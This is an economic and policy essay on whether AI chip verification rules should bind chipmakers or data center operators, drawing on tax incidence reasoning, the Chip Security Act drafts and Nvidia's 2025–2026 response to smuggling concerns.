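Economists have a standard argument that a tax on a sale has the same effect whether the law collects it from the buyer or the seller. If the same were true of verified hardware, a legislature could choose on convenience alone between requiring data center operators to use verified hardware and requiring chipmakers to sell them only verified hardware. Anyone who prefers one rule for another reason needs to explain why the tax argument doesn't apply.

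### Why the side might not matter

Suppose an accelerator sells for $40,000 and the government taxes each sale by $1,000. If the chipmaker owes the tax, it will try to raise its price, but buyers will then want fewer chips. Say the price settles at $40,400, leaving the chipmaker $39,400 after tax. If the buyer owes the tax instead, it will offer less for each chip, and the price will fall to $39,400. With the tax, the buyer again spends $40,400.

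The results match because the market settles only when buyers want, at their full cost, as many chips as chipmakers will supply for what they keep. Those two amounts differ by $1,000 in both cases, and only one pair of amounts fits. How the sides share the tax depends on how strongly each responds to price. If a 1 percent change in price alters the quantity supplied by 1 percent and the quantity demanded by 1.5 percent, buyers bear

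1 ÷ (1 + 1.5) = 40 percent

of the tax, or $400, whichever side the law names.

A verification feature could take the place of the tax and add $1,000 to the cost of each chip. Under a sales rule, the chipmaker adds the feature and recovers what it can in the price. Under an operator duty, buyers refuse chips without the feature, so the chipmaker adds it to keep their business. Only the chipmaker can add a circuit, but that makes no difference here because operators can pay the chipmaker to do it. Under either rule, the same number of chips is sold at $40,400 each, all with the feature.

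This conclusion assumes that both rules cover the same chips, that the government can enforce them equally well, that prices adjust freely, and that the legislature would pass the same law whether it applied to buyers or chipmakers.

Prices did not adjust freely in 2026. Waiting lists form when the price is too low to balance supply and demand. If verification cost operators an extra $1,000 per chip while there was a waiting list, the chipmaker would have no reason to cut its price, because other customers on the list would still pay the old one. This mainly affects whether operators or the chipmaker bear the cost, but if the other assumptions fail, that can determine whether a chip has the feature at all.

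### Chips that one rule covers and the other misses

A duty on operators would cover in-house chips such as Google's TPUs, which a rule triggered by a sale would miss. A rule on chipmakers could cover them too if it used a different trigger. A draft of the Chip Security Act by Huizenga (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, applies when a controlled chip leaves the country or changes hands abroad. It would therefore cover Google shipping controlled TPUs to its own site in Singapore, even though no sale takes place. A broader law could apply when the foundry delivers finished chips to their designer.

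The gap may also matter less for location checks. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, citing two people with direct knowledge, reported that Google already tracks the location of its in-house chips for security. The gap would matter more for a workload meter, because Google has no comparable reason to build one for itself.

The geographic limits of each rule are harder to fix by redrafting. A rule on Nvidia's sales can cover its chips wherever they go, including countries that would never impose a duty on data center operators, but it can't bind a foreign chipmaker that uses no American technology. A duty on operators covers chips of any origin, though only in data centers the country can regulate. A sales rule is therefore much better suited to stopping smuggling from Malaysia to China, but one limited to exports would do almost nothing to show what large American data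 centers are doing.

Under Huizenga's draft, the Commerce Secretary would assess foreign chipmakers' competitiveness every year and could extend export controls to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. If that failed and there were enough foreign chips to undermine the law's goals, the Secretary could waive the law's requirements after giving the responsible committees of Congress a week's notice and a quantitative analysis. A duty on operators wouldn't need these provisions for its home market, because operators there couldn't lawfully use any chip without the feature, whether foreign or American.

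A sales rule normally covers only chips sold after it takes effect. If a chipmaker sells the same number every year and each chip lasts five years, only 20 percent of the chips in use will have the required feature after one year, and 40 percent after two. But AI chip sales have grown fast. If they doubled every year, the shares would be 52 percent after one year and 77 percent after two. Rapid growth therefore makes the omission of older chips less serious, although the remaining 23 percent of a very large stock is still enough for many training runs. A sales rule can also cover some older chips when they change hands, as Huizenga's draft does for transfers within a foreign country.

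### Which side is easier to supervise

A rule on chip sales covers fewer companies than a rule on data center operators, because only a few companies design accelerators that can train a frontier model. If five chipmakers each sell three covered chip models, the regulator has to test 15 chip models. A rule on operators requires the same 15 tests, since operators need to know which chips comply, plus visits to perhaps several hundred sites. This difference matters in export control, where Transformer describes the responsible agency's resources as extremely constrained.

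The reply is that chipmakers are well placed to build a feature but often can't tell what happens to a chip after they sell it. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that smuggled chips had come from "our customers' customers' customer," according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. Only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on global trade compliance, as The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* reported from a New York Times investigation. By the summer of 2025, Nvidia had put the Singapore operator Megaspeed on a list of companies it wouldn't do business with, but shipping records show that more than $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips went to Megaspeed over the next eight months.

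Some evidence is available only at the data center. Huang testified that customers often leave servers in their boxes for weeks or months, and that Megaspeed gave Nvidia the impression it didn't want inspectors to look in every box. An accelerator in a box has no power and can't respond to a location check, so even if the location feature works perfectly, someone has to open the box to confirm that the accelerator is still there.

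A chipmaker can write a right of inspection into its sales contract, but if a customer blocks an inspection, the chipmaker's main remedy is to stop selling to it, and by then the chips may be gone. A domestic regulator enforcing a duty on data center operators could fine the operator or ask a court for a warrant, but it would lack those powers in Malaysia unless the Malaysian government helped. The need for on-site evidence is therefore a good reason to regulate operators at home, where smuggling is less of a concern, but a weaker reason to rely on operators abroad.

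### How breadth changes the chipmaker's decision

The earlier decision rule works for either kind of law. A chipmaker that doesn't build the feature loses the sales the law covers, except those it can replace. The illustrative figures were a total margin of 70 and a 25 percent chance that the law would be in force without a waiver. If a sales rule covers every chip, the expected loss is

0.25 × 1 × 70 = 17.5.

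Resale can't reduce this loss because no lawful customer could take a plain chip. If the rule covers only exports, and exports are 40 percent of sales, the expected loss is

0.25 × 0.4 × 70 = 7.

In a shortage, domestic buyers might take four-fifths of the chips the company could no longer export, which would reduce the loss to 1.4.

| Rule | Share of sales covered | Expected loss with no resale | Expected loss with 80% resale where lawful |
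|---|---|---|---|
| Operator duty | 60% | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| Sales rule, exports only | 40% | 7 | 1.4 |
| Sales rule, all chips | 100% | 17.5 | 17.5 |

The export rule is the weakest of the three even though it puts the duty directly on the chipmaker. The broad sales rule is the strongest because it covers more sales and leaves no other market. An operator duty that somehow covered every buyer would also give 17.5, because in this model a rule's breadth matters and the side of the market that bears the duty has no effect of its own.

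The 80 percent figure is also more plausible for an export rule than for an operator duty. In the example, domestic buyers already take 60 percent of the chips. To absorb 80 percent of the lost exports, they would have to take another 32 percent of output, increasing their purchases by about half. Under the operator duty, the uncovered buyers would have to more than double their purchases. Nvidia's reallocation of its H200 capacity shifted supply from exports to domestic buyers.

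Whether an expected loss of 1.4 is enough to make a chipmaker comply depends on the cost of complying. Designing and manufacturing the feature into every chip would cost 1.0. If domestic buyers who provide 5 percent of the domestic margin refused the feature, and waiting customers replaced four-fifths of that business, refusals would add about 0.4. The total cost would then almost equal the expected loss, so any event that made the law more likely to bind could make complying the less expensive choice.

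The government might be more willing to waive a broad rule than a narrow one, because banning a dominant chipmaker's whole output would stop most data center construction. Without a shortage, the broad sales rule would lose its advantage over the operator duty if its chance of binding fell from 25 to 15 percent, since 0.15 × 70 is 10.5, the same as the operator duty's figure. With 80 percent resale, that chance would have to fall to 3 percent.

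### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal for a sales rule is the Chip Security Act, which covers exports. A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced it in the House on May 15, 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill's wording has changed since then.

Huizenga's draft, dated August 29, 2025, would have given the Commerce Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that permits location verification. The Secretary could use only technology that was feasible on the day the law passed. A version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 instead calls for reliable verification, to the greatest extent practicable, of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

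Either version would let an exporter comply without a new chip. The 2025 draft accepts periodic audits at the customer's site, a location check using a trusted server, or another method the Secretary considers reliable. It also accepts certification by an American-headquartered company, or its subsidiaries, that all the chips are accounted for, if the Secretary finds that the company keeps them under secure control. The draft states that it does not require the Secretary to mandate location hardware. Rehman reads the March version the same way and says that inspection is one of about four methods and that the Commerce Department would decide which to use.

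If Commerce chose audits, operators would admit inspectors to count their chips. A sales rule of this kind could have excellent coverage without requiring Nvidia to change its chip designs. It would also depend on operators, even though it names the exporter as the responsible company.

Stronger requirements could come later. The draft gives the Secretary two years to assess improvements and two more to require any the assessment recommends. If the president signed such a law at the end of 2026, the first requirement would be due by the end of 2027 and the improvements by the end of 2030. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that these periods are too long. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an operator could move evidence before inspectors arrived. The second objection is sound, and Commerce could meet it by requiring surprise visits in its regulations.

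The draft also offers chipmakers some benefits. Commerce could process export licenses faster for chips with the improvements, and would recommend looser export controls where better mechanisms justified them. A foreign buyer that wanted its chips sooner might then ask for the improvements, even though no law required it to.

#### Status in December 2026

The Chip Security Act is one of three chip measures in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, has said he will work to keep them in the final version. The Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them when the article appeared. The bills were still before Congress on December 3.

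Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures will pass as high as 65 percent, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). This is an advocate's estimate, and it isn't broken down by measure. But the defense bill improves the odds. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued that the president wants the bill's military spending and so will have to sign almost anything attached to it.

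#### The case for the Act and the objections

Supporters present the Act as a way to sell more chips abroad. The Foundation for American Innovation argues in *The Chip Security Act* that confidence about where chips end up would let the United States spread its technology aggressively without helping its adversaries. It also points out that chipmakers could choose their own verification method.

The Semiconductor Industry Association replies that the requirements are untested and may be infeasible. Technology and semiconductor trade associations asked in a letter for validation "at a global deployment scale" before the Act takes effect. The Center for AI Safety calls this a catch-22, because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide the validation. It also quotes Nvidia calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop."

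The objection that verification is infeasible is weak against a law that accepts site audits and limits the Secretary to technology that already works. It would be stronger against a law that required location checks on every exported chip. The objection that nobody has tested such checks at scale is more serious. Nvidia's monitoring tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is less than 5 percent of the 2.2 million accelerators it shipped to China alone in 2025, by IDC's count. Those customers also chose to run the tool, so their experience shows that it works for a cooperative operator, but not that it would stop a smuggler who removes it.

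Another objection is that foreign customers will buy elsewhere. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons. Foreign manufacturers then advertised satellites without American parts, and he argues that the Act could do the same to American chips. He also points to Huawei's rising sales in China.

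The satellite precedent is relevant evidence of how customers respond to burdensome export rules, but treating satellites as weapons was a much heavier restriction than checking a chip's location. Huawei's growth in China is poor evidence about buyers in other countries, because Chinese customers faced American bans and pressure from Beijing to buy Chinese chips. A rule on American data center operators would almost entirely avoid the objection about losing foreign customers, since it wouldn't change the terms for foreign buyers unless chipmakers put the verification feature in every chip.

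#### Political resistance

Whether a rule legally falls on buyers or chipmakers makes no difference in the tax argument, but it matters in Congress because companies lobby hardest against duties that fall on them. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), relaying a report by the news site Semafor, cites former congressional staff who said Nvidia told them in 2025 that the Act's location provision couldn't be done. One said a committee spent six months correcting what the company had told other offices. Others said Nvidia got a range of bills weakened because few staff had the technical knowledge to argue. Having few chipmakers makes a sales rule cheap to enforce, but it also leaves the regulator dependent on those companies for technical advice.

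A duty on operators would face the same problem. It would cover Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which have many lobbyists. Some operators also dislike export rules. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that the pending measures could hurt Microsoft and OpenAI, which are trying to build data centers overseas. But the same article attributes the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 elections partly to their opposition to the AI industry and data centers. A duty on data center operators may therefore be easier to pass in 2027 than a year earlier, even if chipmakers remained easier to supervise.

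### Nvidia's conduct from 2025 to 2026

Nvidia's response to the Act is the closest we have to direct evidence of how a chipmaker behaves when a sales rule is pending. In 2025, the company opposed the location provision in public and in private. According to the Semafor report, it told congressional staff that tracking would need entirely new technology and would be easy to fool, and its lobbyists warned of security holes. In August, its chief security officer published an article against building backdoors and kill switches into chips. The draft that Huizenga prepared the same month did not require backdoors or kill switches.

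In December 2025, TRT World reported that Nvidia had built location software and demonstrated it privately. Customers could choose whether to install it. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia confirmed that the tool, later called Fleet Intelligence, could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. Nvidia therefore had a working version of something it had recently called impossible, although a check that an honest customer installs is easier to build than one that a smuggler can't fool.

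Nvidia released the tool to all customers in May 2026. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) describes a service for monitoring the health and integrity of large groups of GPUs, which benefits the operator. As late as October, Nvidia was playing down the problem the Act addresses, telling MIT Technology Review that the known diversion of chips was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

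In early November, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had made tracking a condition for its official partners in Southeast Asia. On November 12, MIT Technology Review published Representative Bill Foster's account that Nvidia had privately given assurances it could meet the Act's requirements. Huang resigned the same day, after reports of his relationship with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. He denies believing that she was a spy. The Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access the following week, and Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23.

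On November 30, Nvidia required neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in AI) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It also said it trusted Congress to set limits on exports to countries of concern. The Standard called this a notable shift for a company that had long resisted such controls.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement and did not explain how it would verify location during audits. Reports differ on what Nvidia can see. TecnoAndroid describes software that sends data to a cloud service Nvidia runs, while Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* cites a TechCrunch report that the tool doesn't give Nvidia data directly and can't identify smuggled chips by itself. Both could be true if Nvidia runs the service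 without access to each customer's results, but neither report says so.

#### What changed Nvidia's position

The pending Act is one plausible cause. It had been before Congress for about seven months when news of the location software emerged, and its chances of passing improved sharply in November 2026. This fits the decision rule, because in the export example, raising the chance that the law binds from 25 to 50 percent doubles the expected loss in a shortage from 1.4 to 2.8, well above the cost of complying. Nvidia may also have hoped that a voluntary program would persuade Congress to pass a milder law or none.

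The scandal better explains the timing of the announcement, which Nvidia made the day before Huang's first interview with House committees. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) presents the announcement as a response to lawmakers' scrutiny. But the scandal can't explain why the tool existed, and the condition for Southeast Asian partners came before Huang's resignation.

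Another, simpler explanation for the choice of companies is that Nvidia was mostly responding to the remote access rule, which was already in force, and that the Act had little to do with it. The rule makes suppliers find out whom foreign data centers serve, and eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* gives compliance with it as a main reason for the requirement. Neoclouds outside the United States are also the customers most likely to rent chips to Chinese companies.

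Customers' wishes probably help explain why Fleet Intelligence exists, because operators benefit from monitoring their chips. They don't explain well why it would be compulsory, since a company doesn't usually have to order customers to accept something they want. However, some customers may want the tool to help them get export approval. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped it get approval for GPUs.

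These causes overlapped too closely to separate by dates alone. If Congress dropped the Act and Nvidia kept the requirement, the pending law would look less important. A similar requirement from AMD would suggest that the pending law mattered, because AMD faces the same bills without the same scandal.

#### A chipmaker's duty on operators

In this case, the government pressured Nvidia, and Nvidia imposed a duty on the operators that buy its chips. This is the opposite of what the argument for operator duties predicts. Nvidia could do this because chips were scarce and neoclouds had few other suppliers.

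The episode suggests that in a shortage, chipmakers can put pressure on operators more easily than operators can on chipmakers. But it is weak evidence that a sales rule would change the chips themselves. Nvidia extended the use of software it already had, and the episode has not yet led to a redesigned accelerator. The requirement also leaves out American operators and the largest cloud companies, which are the main targets of an operator duty. Even among foreign customers, the tool's coverage is still limited. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by Freedom Bunker, the Megaspeed sales that Nvidia disclosed to the government were about 50,000 chips too low. That is half the number of GPUs the tool covered worldwide.

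### Combined designs

A legislature could regulate both sides by requiring chipmakers to build the circuit and operators to switch it on. The chipmaker would be liable if the circuit was missing or defective, and the operator if it disabled the circuit or failed to report. This would address the problem that arose under CALEA, when many carriers left wiretap software installed but inactive.

Starting the sales rule before the operator duty would give operators time to buy compliant chips. If the sales rule took effect in January 2029 and the operator duty followed a year later, for new chips only, the regulator would have less reason to grant operators a waiver. The chipmaker could still miss its date, but it could no longer argue that customers didn't want the feature, because the law would already have set the date by which they would need it.

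Another combination would use an operator duty at home and a sales rule for exports, with one technical standard for both. In the example, suppose all domestic sales go to covered operators. The duty then covers 60 percent of the chips and the export rule the other 40 percent. In a shortage, the expected loss is 2.1 from the duty alone and 1.4 from the export rule alone. If one statute contained both rules, so that they took effect or failed together, the expected loss would be 17.5, because each rule would close the market where the chipmaker could otherwise sell its plain chips.

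Passing them separately would lose much of that benefit. If each law had an independent 25 percent chance of binding, both would bind only 6.25 percent of the time. Allowing for the cases in which just one binds, the expected loss in a shortage would be

(0.0625 × 70) + (0.1875 × 8.4) + (0.1875 × 5.6) = 7.

The chipmaker loses 8.4 if only the operator duty is in force and 5.6 if only the export rule is. A loss of 7 is still enough to justify the feature, but it is less than half of what a single statute would produce.

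A single statute would give both chipmakers and large operators a reason to fight it, so it may be less likely to pass than either half alone. In a shortage, though, the combined statute would need only a 10 percent chance of binding to match the expected loss from the two separate laws, so a legislature could accept considerably worse odds.

The two duties could also leave companies blaming each other. If a chip stops responding, the chipmaker can claim that the operator tampered with it, and the operator can claim that the firmware failed. The law could make the operator report the failure within 30 days and hand over the chip for testing on request. If the same fault appeared in chips at several unrelated sites, the chipmaker would have to repair it at its own expense.

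Abroad, an export license could replace the operator duty. To get its chips, the buyer would have to keep the feature on and admit inspectors, and the supplier would have to report a refusal. This is close to what Nvidia now asks of foreign neoclouds, except that a public authority would set the terms and could deny later shipments from every American chipmaker. If Megaspeed refused to open its boxes under a license condition, it could lose access to AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's.
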